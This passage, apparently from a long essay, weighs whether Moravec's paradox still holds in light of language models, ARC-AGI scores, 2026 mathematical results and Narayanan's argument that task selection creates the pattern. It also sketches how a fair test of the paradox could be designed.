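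The index also gives no dates, and adding them takes further assumptions. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, put the paradox into a model of economic growth in which a task becomes automatable once there is enough computing power to replace all the human labor it uses. In his numerical example, computing power grows by about 22% a year and physical work needs ten million times as much of it as mental work. Mental work becomes automatable after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap follows directly from the assumed ratio:

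ln(10,000,000) / 0.2 ≈ 81 years

Bara offered these numbers as an illustration. With a ratio of one thousand, the gap would be about 35 years.

Schaal has published the scores, so other researchers can test them as they stand. They would need to record which tasks machines can do in 2030 and, separately, which tasks employers have automated. They could then check whether the index predicted either outcome better than a simple division into desk and manual jobs.

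## Whether large language models have reversed the paradox

Frey and Osborne considered writing and illustration among the kinds of work safest from automation, but machines could do both before they could do plumbing. Some people take this to mean that large language models reversed Moravec's paradox, others that they confirmed it, and others that the line between what is easy and hard for machines has moved.

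### Reversed, confirmed or moved

The case for a reversal is that large language models can hold a conversation, which had been hard for machines, but are bad at things computers had always done well. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) counts conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded sidewalk. Less than two years later, millions of people were conversing with ChatGPT. *AI and the End of Programming*, a 2023 essay, calls language models "strangely uncomputerlike" and lists logical consistency among their weaknesses.

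The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, came close to this view in November 2022. He said that people in the 1960s or 1970s would have expected machines to take over manual labor first, then mathematics and science, and finally art, poetry and music. The truth, he said, was "the exact opposite". But he didn't mention Moravec, and only part of his order contradicts the paradox. Aaronson thought the physical world had been by far the hardest for AI, as Moravec would have expected. The surprise for Moravec is that poetry came before mathematics. (Aaronson also doubted that anyone had predicted this order, though Simon had foreseen part of it.)

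Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, changed his mind about how hard creativity would be for AI. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying at a conference in 2014 that computers were "nowhere near" being good at anything that required judgment, creativity or empathy. At the same conference nine years later, he said creativity had been easier for AI than people thought.

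Creative work is weak evidence of a reversal, however, because it was never easy for people. Most can't write a publishable poem or draw a magazine illustration. If machines can, then the belief that creativity is safe from automation is wrong, but that belief is separate from Moravec's. Evidence for a reversal has to come from conversation and common sense.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends the opposite view. Language is recent in evolutionary terms, so Erdil finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots. He ranks chess as easiest for machines, then language, then muscle control. He expected machines to take over the abstract parts of research, software engineering and novel writing before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Since then, machines have proved famous conjectures while robots are still learning housework, which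 fits his forecast. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also treats the paradox as still true.

These two camps mostly agree about what happened, but they disagree, as Pinker and Brooks already did, about whether conversation is one of the things that are easy for people and hard for machines. If it is, its early arrival in machines counts against the paradox, whereas if it is a recent human invention like chess, its early arrival counts in favor. The evolutionary argument can accommodate either result, because speech is recent but almost every child learns it without lessons. Explaining chatbots after they appeared therefore does little to support the argument.

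The third view is that the important difference is now between skills people have recorded in text, pictures or code and skills nobody has recorded. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, has made an argument that tends to support this view. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes him as saying that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world rather than from language.

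Li divides office work itself into tasks that are easier and harder for machines. He gives the example of an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer, whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The oncologist reads the same scans a program would. But the oncologist can learn only through conversation whether the daughter's insistence reflects the patient's wishes or her own grief, so nobody could have written that down beforehand. By contrast, Li thinks machines could gradually acquire a pilot's knowledge of a harbor.

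Li's version is hard to test because he holds that a diagnosis signed by a physician and an identical one from an algorithm are different social acts. A program could therefore match every doctor's decision without refuting him. The simpler version, about records, makes clearer predictions.

| View | What language models should do well early | What should stay hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Conversation, common sense | Arithmetic, proofs |
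| Confirmed | Proofs, programming, then language | Seeing, housework |
| Moved to recorded skills | Anything that text, pictures or code cover well | Anything people know but have not recorded |

### Common sense

For years, researchers tested machines' common sense with Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. People answer almost without thinking, but a program needs to know something about objects and containers.

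At a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. In 2019, a language model with extra training on similar sentences reached about 90%, close to human level. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 did nearly as well without that training.

The test was easier than its designers intended because its wording often gave statistical clues to the answer. In 2019, researchers built a larger set called WinoGrande and filtered out many of these clues. The best model at the time scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. Models therefore improved, but more slowly than the original test suggested.

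Language models improved at common-sense reasoning as well as conversation. *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023) judged them unreliable at common-sense reasoning, but still the most powerful and general technology released for it. It also described an older approach, in which experts spent several hundred person-years building a database of tens of millions of statements by hand. Language models got further by learning from text that people had written for other purposes, which supports the view that records matter.

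The models' mistakes suggest the same thing. Aaronson liked to ask whether a four-legged zebra or a two-legged cheetah would win a race, and GPT-3 confidently chose the cheetah. Plenty of text describes cheetahs as fast, but very little mentions two-legged ones. He warned against relying on such examples, though, because the next model often got them right.

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested the influence of training text more directly. They had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure was the same.

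The need for common sense also weakens the view that the paradox was confirmed. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which the paradox's proponents consider hard for machines. If so, reasoning in general was never easy for machines. Early programs could reason only where somebody had stated all the rules.

### From failed sums to new theorems

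In OpenAI's 2020 tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error after seeing a few examples. It got about a quarter of four-digit sums right and fewer than one in ten five-digit sums. It solved only 21.3% of problems with three single-digit numbers and two operations.

These failures are the best evidence for a reversal, since a pocket calculator from the 1970s could do all these sums. But only one kind of program failed. The computers running GPT-3 were performing trillions of correct multiplications every second while the model got five-digit addition wrong. Later language models could use the computer's ability to calculate by writing and running short programs.

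The models also improved quickly at mathematics. In late 2022, Aaronson thought GPT could solve high-school problems stated in English and was beginning to solve some contest problems. He could easily imagine mathematicians using such models in about five years, at least to prove the minor results in their papers.

By mid-2025, some models did well in contests but still made elementary mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that its model o1 would rank among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that the best models still had trouble with tasks such as counting the letters in a word. (A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it doesn't see the spelling as a reader does.)

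The same paper tests models on famous puzzles altered to make them trivial. The models solved many of the originals but often failed the easy versions, apparently because they had memorized the original solutions. A person who could solve the original would find the altered puzzle easier, but the models did worse on it because the written record contained the harder original, as the recorded-skills view predicts.

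In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* credited the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the next model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Models were already doing more than proving minor results before Aaronson's five years had passed.

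The reversal in mathematics was therefore temporary. Language models could hold conversations before they could add reliably, but within about six years of GPT-3's arithmetic errors, they were solving research problems. Anyone who concluded in 2022 that poetry was easy for AI and logic was hard would have forecast the next four years poorly.

New proofs also count against the simplest version of the recorded-skills view, because nobody had written them down for the models to learn. Its supporters can reply that people have recorded the methods of proof, and that a model can practice with a computer checking its work. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim, which now implies that machines should also do well at any task a computer can check, even if people have left few examples of it.

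### Simple visual judgments

Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that people stopped using it after neural networks became good at recognizing objects around 2012. But vision involves more than naming the main object in a photograph.

In 2024, researchers released BLINK, a set of visual tests that people can mostly answer at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People got 96% right. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model for images, got 51%, compared with 38% for guessing. BlindTest, another test from that year, used plain shapes and asked questions such as whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Four leading models averaged about 58%, while a person would be expected to score 100%.

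A 2025 test used familiar pictures with one thing changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The models got only about 17% of the counting questions right. Most of their wrong answers gave the number for the normal version, such as three stripes for the logo.

The poor results on BLINK and BlindTest fit Moravec's original claim. The results on the altered pictures fit the recorded-skills view better, because the models' mistakes matched what most pictures show. Erdil would accept part of each explanation. He argues that machines master a task sooner if evolution has done little to improve people's ability at it, and also if the machines can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

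All these scores are from 2024 and 2025 models, and models at the end of 2026 may not have the same failures. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the best model yet at using a computer, which often involves reading a screen. This suggests progress, but using a computer doesn't test whether a model can judge depth or count the legs on an unusual animal.

### The ARC puzzles

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around problems that people can solve without specialist knowledge. He published the first version in 2019, and a foundation called ARC Prize now runs the series.

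In versions 1 and 2, each task shows a few pairs of grids of colored squares. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy task, the rule might be to color in any area enclosed by an outline. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. For version 2, the organizers had between two and ten members of the public attempt each task and kept only the tasks that at least two people solved. An ordinary person can therefore do any of these tasks, but a task that eight out of ten people failed could still have qualified, so not every task is easy for most people.

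Version 3, which ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The organizers tested about 500 members of the public, and people solved all the games. At launch, the best AI models scored below 1%.

| Date | Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
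| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | Not yet released |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Not yet released |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | No score |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Most of these scores come from ARC Prize. The 70.3% comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, with a score of about 80%.

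In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI reports that in one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the company turned on both features.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Some of the models' apparent inability to play simple games came from a lack of memory that the software could supply.

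The early scores on version 2 are good evidence for the paradox, because models managed a task that people find hard before one that people find much easier. In the spring of 2025, models could already compete with strong students in mathematics, but o3 solved only 3% of puzzles that members of the public could do. The same pattern appeared in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 had solved an old conjecture but scored below 8% on version 3.

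But the gap closed quickly. Scores on version 2 rose from 3% to nearly 90% in about thirteen months. In mid-2026, ARC Prize still described the games in version 3 as easy for people and hard for AI, but by September a model had an almost perfect score on the adapted setup. A forecaster who used the paradox to predict that AI would struggle with these puzzles for years would have been wrong.

The organizers made this kind of error themselves. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, they suspected that machines would need many more moves than people, even in games the machines could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figure leaves out players who never finished a level, so the comparison is with the more successful people. Models that had struggled to reach expert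 standard in other games with little practice could learn these games quickly.

Low-cost systems also improved in the foundation's competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware. The winning score on version 2 rose from 24% in 2025, according to ARC Prize, to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for version 2 and 75.56% for version 3. On the version 3 games, the entry tried short sequences of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It did no training on the test games.

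The puzzles are new to the models, so their success counts against the idea that AI can do only what people have recorded. But the puzzles are not entirely unlike the training data. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's usual numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the question mentioned neither ARC nor colors. This suggests that the model had been trained on many ARC puzzles. Programmers can also generate and check similar puzzles automatically, so practice material is plentiful even where human examples are scarce.

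### Why a puzzle on a screen is not housework

People solve ARC puzzles mainly by looking at them, but in the usual tests a model receives each grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a color. The model never has to work out where one object ends and another begins in a photograph. ARC is therefore a formal task by the definitions used here, even though it feels visual to people.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes described the games in a compact shorthand that resembled algebra. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. When the organizers let the model run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one to solve a maze and another to predict where the guards would move.

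In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) welcomed this because he had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He said the key unanswered question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of real surroundings.

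A better comparison with housework is making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a test for machines that Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Most adults would find this no harder than an ARC game. But the robot has no list of coordinates to work from. It has to use cameras and touch to estimate which cupboard holds the cups, how full the jug is and how firmly to grip the handle, and its estimates will be slightly wrong.

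Time and mistakes also matter more in a kitchen than in an ARC game. The game pauses until the model moves, while coffee keeps pouring until the robot stops it. A bad move in the game wastes one action, but dropping a cup breaks it. A company can also run thousands of copies of a game at once to give a model practice, whereas a robot practicing in a real kitchen can work only as fast as its arms move.

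Success at ARC therefore shows that people's ease with a digital task is a poor guide to how long AI will struggle with it, but it is weak evidence about physical tasks. Robots' difficulty with housework remains the strongest evidence that the paradox still holds, though it doesn't show why, because both explanations predict it. Erdil's evolutionary argument predicts it because movement is an ancient ability, and the recorded-skills view predicts it because people have left few records of the forces their hands apply.

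Giving robots as rich a record of chores to learn from as language models have of writing would test the two explanations against each other. If robots then improved as quickly as chatbots did, missing data would have been the main obstacle. If they stayed clumsy, Moravec's claim that movement is harder in itself would look much stronger.

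## Whether the choice of tasks creates the pattern

People usually discuss Moravec's paradox using tasks they find interesting, such as chess, laundry and the ARC puzzles. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks this choice of tasks creates the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, he wrote that nobody had tested the paradox, and that it is a statement about what AI researchers consider worth working on.

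### Four groups of tasks

A direct test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and check whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. Narayanan argues that AI researchers have been doing this informally with a biased sample. His argument has four steps:

1. A task can be easy for both people and machines, hard for both, or easy for one and hard for the other, which makes four groups.
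2. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these without any fuss.
3. Researchers also tend to ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts or building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that collects its energy), because there is almost no progress to discuss.
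4. Every remaining task is hard for people or for machines but not for both, so the two kinds of difficulty must be negatively correlated.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly over the four groups. The examples in the table are Narayanan's.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25, such as tic-tac-toe | 25, such as soccer |
| Hard for people | 25, such as searching the web | 25, such as building a Dyson sphere |

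To get the correlation, multiply the sizes of the two groups where people and machines agree, and subtract the product of the two where they differ. Then divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

All 100 tasks: (25 × 25 − 25 × 25) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0

Without the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both: (0 × 0 − 25 × 25) / √(25 × 25 × 25 × 25) = −1

Dropping the tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, turns no correlation into a perfect negative one. If there were 40 tasks in each of these two groups and 10 in each of the other two, the correlation would start at +0.6 and still become −1. Even if researchers discussed five of the original 25 tasks in each of these groups, along with all the tasks in the other two, the correlation would be −0.67.

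So the usual examples are not evidence of a negative correlation across all tasks. This doesn't show that the paradox is false, because that correlation could still be negative. Narayanan's subtitle, which calls the paradox "neither true nor useful", therefore goes further than his argument. He and Sayash Kapoor were more careful in AI Snake Oil's *Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), where they said they didn't know whether the paradox had any merit but strongly suspected that it was a just-so story.

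A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly argues that people remember the cases that surprised them and forget that single-digit arithmetic is easy for everyone. It concludes that we can learn very little about how hard a task is for machines from how hard it is for people. Erdil, who defends the paradox, also claims only that the two are weakly correlated "at best". Narayanan's argument doesn't refute this weaker claim, which is enough reason for forecasters not to rely on their intuition.

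It is also hard to say which group a task belongs in. A reader commenting on the essay in Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objected that soccer takes a lot of learning, while searching the web is easy for anyone who can read and just takes time. "Hard" can mean difficult to learn, slow or unpleasant, and a task's group may depend on which meaning we use.

### NP-complete problems and the proofs of 2026

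Narayanan's most technical example of tasks that are hard for both people and AI is NP-complete problems. He wrote that there are "strong mathematical reasons" to think they will "forever be hard for AI". In one of them, 3-SAT, the task is to determine whether each variable in a set can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition involves three variables. A proposed answer is easy to check, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

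Mathematicians have proved that an efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for all of them. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch explained why he doubts that one does. He said the many failed attempts to find one were "not mathematical evidence". He was more impressed that a single method would solve so many problems, but he didn't consider that a proof either. Narayanan's "strong mathematical reasons" are therefore a well-supported but unproven belief.

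In October 2026, AI refuted a related belief. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c greater than zero. Lance Fortnow, who writes the same blog as Gasarch, explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

2^(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. This exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so for large enough problems the algorithm beats 2^(cn) however small c is. It gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

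The algorithm also makes no practical difference to 3-SAT. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it would ever beat the method practical programs already use. He also thought that few real problems apart from codebreaking still needed an efficient method for NP-complete problems, because other techniques now work well enough. Narayanan's example was therefore weak even before October, since machines could already solve many of the cases people care about.

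AI's progress was in discovering algorithms and proofs, which is a different task from solving 3-SAT problems. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that computer science was a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs. Less than five years later, he admitted that AI was finding the proofs itself. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), AI also proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that NP-complete problems have no efficient method. This result fits Narayanan's expectation.

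Narayanan's remark about science also soon became outdated. He wrote in January that AI reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But he was describing AI as it stood in January, not forecasting its future, and he allowed that a breakthrough in reasoning could come the next day.

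He had also suggested that AI reasoning might be limited by a lack of verifiers, which are quick and accurate ways to check an answer. Mathematics has verifiers such as Lean, whereas a lawyer's argument has none, so the new proofs fit that suggestion, though they fit poorly with his view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Choosing which questions to ask is more open-ended than proving theorems, and Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to take charge of it.

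These results don't affect the logic of the selection argument, which requires only that some tasks, such as building a Dyson sphere, be hard for both humans and AI. But they weaken the premise that researchers ignore such tasks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model.

Tasks can also change groups. If machines learned to do ten of the table's 25 tasks that are hard for both people and machines, the correlation across all 100 would fall from 0 to −0.2, without any selection of tasks. If they learned ten of the tasks like soccer instead, it would rise to +0.2. The paradox can therefore become more or less accurate as AI improves.

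### Milestones chosen in advance

The best reply to Narayanan is that a forecast error doesn't depend on how hard a task is for people. Grace and colleagues wrote their list of 32 tasks in 2016, before anyone knew which would come early, so nobody could remove the inconvenient ones later. If the formal tasks on such a list came earlier than forecast and the physical ones later, selective memory could not be the reason. Under lenient grading, the physical tasks on their list that have come due did run later relative to forecast than the formal ones, but strict grading nearly removes the difference.

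But Grace and colleagues had to choose the 32 tasks. Only three involved robots, and none was as far beyond current technology as building a Dyson sphere. The list determines which errors we see, although even a biased list can't create errors by itself, since a forecaster who knew enough would be right about any task. Laundry, for example, may have been included because robots had already struggled with it for years. Three other physical tasks might have produced different errors.

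Luck matters too with so few tasks. Suppose the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, so that each robot task had an even chance of coming late, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three would be late is

3 × (1/2)³ + (1/2)³ = 1/2.

Under the lenient grading, laundry and LEGO were late and the road race was early. If each task were equally likely to be early or late, at least two of the three would be late half the time. So although the reply to Narayanan is correct in principle, this list is too short to establish much about physical tasks.

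### The AI effect

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. This is known as the AI effect, popularly summarized as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognizing speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary software.

The AI effect can make the paradox seem permanent, because when machines master one example of it, people switch to another that machines haven't mastered. For instance, people still cite the paradox but no longer use computer vision as an example.

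The designers of the ARC puzzles do something similar on purpose, by keeping only tasks that people can solve. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that members of the public succeeded in 75% of their attempts at version 2. When models caught up, ARC Prize released version 3. This is a sensible way to find AI's weaknesses, but each new version will seem to support the paradox when it first appears, because the designers looked for tasks that fit it.

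Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about a "neverending shell game" of this kind. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that an AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was a reason to panic. Now that it has happened, some people say that of course AI can do that, and that they will take notice when it does something else.

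People sometimes have good reason to change their minds about a task. After Deep Blue, it was reasonable to conclude that chess required less general intelligence than researchers had thought, but a machine had still reached the milestone. A grader who raises the standard after a machine meets it can end up counting an early milestone as a late one.

### One proof or a thousand shirts

Standards also differ between domains. A machine has to prove a theorem only once, but a useful robot has to succeed almost every time. OpenAI's 372 problems were about 9% of those it had posed. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems posed. That was an extraordinary achievement for open problems in mathematics, but a laundry robot that folded only 6% of shirts would be useless.

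A short calculation shows how much this matters. If each attempt at a proof has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

If a robot has a 99% chance of folding each garment correctly, the chance that it folds 100 without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The first calculation overstates how well the theorem prover would do, because a model that fails once may keep failing at the same step. Even so, a fairly unreliable prover can look more capable than a robot that rarely makes mistakes.

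The three robot tasks in the 2016 survey are consistent with this explanation. The road race came early and required only one good run, while laundry came late and required steady performance. But the survey also required machines to prove theorems "routinely", so its standards were not always easier for formal tasks.

It is reasonable to hold robots to a stricter standard, because their mistakes can do lasting damage and reliability is part of what makes physical work difficult. A fair comparison would therefore give two dates for every task, one for the first success and one for reliable success, so that a single proof is compared with a single folded shirt.

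### How to design a fair test

Researchers have compared how hard the same problems are for people and for AI, but only on a small scale. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used five families of puzzles, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Within a family, puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for AI models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. *CogToM* (2026), which tests how well models understand people's minds, has a similar result. On most kinds of task, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. The exception was perception, where the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%.

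These results don't refute the paradox, because the same tasks within a domain could be harder for both people and machines even if the two differ in which domains are hard for them. A commenter on the forum post about memory made this point. A large maze is harder than a small one for both, but that doesn't show whether mazes are harder than walking for machines, so a fair test has to compare tasks across domains.

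It also needs a list of tasks compiled for another purpose. The O\*NET database of jobs would be a good start. Researchers could draw tasks from it at random and assign them to domains before anyone made a forecast. They would need a second list for unpaid everyday activities, such as getting dressed.

Neither list would include many tasks that no person can do, so the test would cover ordinary human activities and not every possible task. No list of every possible task exists, and the correlation in such a list would depend on how we counted tasks. Multiplication, for example, could be one task or a separate task for every pair of numbers.

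The researchers would then have to measure difficulty for people instead of guessing it. They could record how many adults can do each task after an hour of practice, and how long experts take to learn it. They could also use differences between trained workers, as Schaal did. These measures may disagree, so it would be better to report them separately than to combine them into one score.

In a test of forecasts, the same people should give probabilities for tasks in every domain. The rules should specify in advance how many attempts a machine gets, how long it has, what help it may receive and how often it must succeed. Judges should not know the forecasts or work for AI companies. They should record whether any well-equipped lab tried each task, so that neglected tasks aren't mistaken for difficult ones.

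Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend similar safeguards. They want forecasters to be independent of the organizations whose future they predict. They also want evaluators to keep some test questions secret and add new ones regularly, because AI often masters leading benchmarks within two years. To test the paradox, evaluators should draw any new tasks at random from the original list. Adding only tasks that current models fail would bring back the selection problem.

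The test would need many tasks. Suppose half the milestones in one domain arrive later than forecast, and 70% do in another. To meet the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), researchers would need about 90 tasks in each domain. The 2016 survey had three robot tasks. Researchers would need even more tasks if one breakthrough could determine the outcome of many at once, and they would have to wait years for the forecast dates to pass.

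## Why some abilities came sooner than others

Machines acquired some abilities long before others, though the choice of examples may exaggerate Moravec's paradox. They could name objects in photographs by about 2012, hold a conversation by 2022 and settle famous mathematical questions by 2026, but they still can't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Researchers have explained this order by how long a skill has been evolving, how much recorded material machines can learn from, and whether a computer can check the answers. These explanations often predict the same order, so the most useful evidence comes from abilities for which their predictions differ.

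### Evolution and computing power

Moravec argued that natural selection has had far longer to improve vision and movement than to improve abstract thought. The human brain is therefore very efficient at seeing but bad at arithmetic, which makes its arithmetic much easier for a programmer to match.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and the result depended heavily on how he scaled. Counting neurons gave ten trillion instructions a second. He recalled in 2004 that he later switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and that this raised the estimate to 100 trillion. An older comparison of switching operations in brains and circuits had given only one trillion.

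A total for the whole brain doesn't say which abilities machines will match first. For that, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also considered how well people use their brains on each task:

computing power needed = power of the whole brain × share a person can apply to the task

Moravec put a person's ability at arithmetic at less than one instruction a second, so people apply almost none of their brain's computing power to it, and even the earliest computers were ahead of them. In chess, Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running three trillion instructions a second. If Garry Kasparov played about as well, he was applying roughly a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to the game. Moravec counted this as support for his estimate of the brain's power, which he had scaled up from the retina. It is weak support, because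 he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency and simply judged a thirtieth to be plausible.

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and growing computing power to a flood. Arithmetic and memorization were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048. Computers did become good at arithmetic and chess first, but it is less clear that the other abilities followed his order. Machines could converse, which is a large part of social interaction, several years before they could prove major new theorems.

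Computing power clearly mattered. Moravec noted that a million instructions a second were enough to track a white line, 100 million to follow a road and about ten billion to find objects in clutter. But computing power can't be the whole explanation, because graphics cards have now reached his estimate of the entire brain's computing power and robots are still clumsy.

His history also suggests a simpler reason why chess came early, which is that chess programs ran on faster computers. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers worked on machines that ran about a million instructions a second. Chess was the main visible exception, because computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity. A typical AI or robotics program had 500 million instructions a second in 1998, while Deep Blue had the equivalent of 6,000 times that in 1997. Chess might have looked less easy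 if robots had received the same hardware.

### Erdil's revision and his forecast

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but leaves out how a person acquires skills. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes (Erdil's own figure is 400 megabytes). That is less than one hundred-thousandth of the space needed, so evolution could have shaped only the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts.

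A person must therefore learn most things after birth. Erdil estimates how much computing this takes by multiplying the brain's speed by the number of seconds in roughly the first 30 years of life:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Erdil (2025) says in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the largest AI training runs passed 10²⁴ operations about two years earlier. Leading models are also trained on far more data than a person takes in. He concludes that if they still do some things worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms for those things.

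He expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are both ancient and important for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are not, so selection for the skill was weak until human culture developed.

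This argument also explains why people misjudge difficulty. Where selection has been strong, nearly everyone ends up close to the best available design. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbor's, though one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a task hard when experts far outperform everyone else, so they mistake the skills evolution refined most for easy ones. Erdil suggests treating a large gap between typical and top performers, after equal training, as one sign among several that machines will master a task early.

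A commenter on his essay objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far better than ordinary people at physical skills. Another replied that these sports are recent, and that ability varies less in older activities. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and a healthy 30-year-old can walk the same distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. A casual chess player given 4.5 times as long to think as a champion would still lose. This defense is fair, but its supporters could dismiss any physical skill that varies widely by calling it recent.

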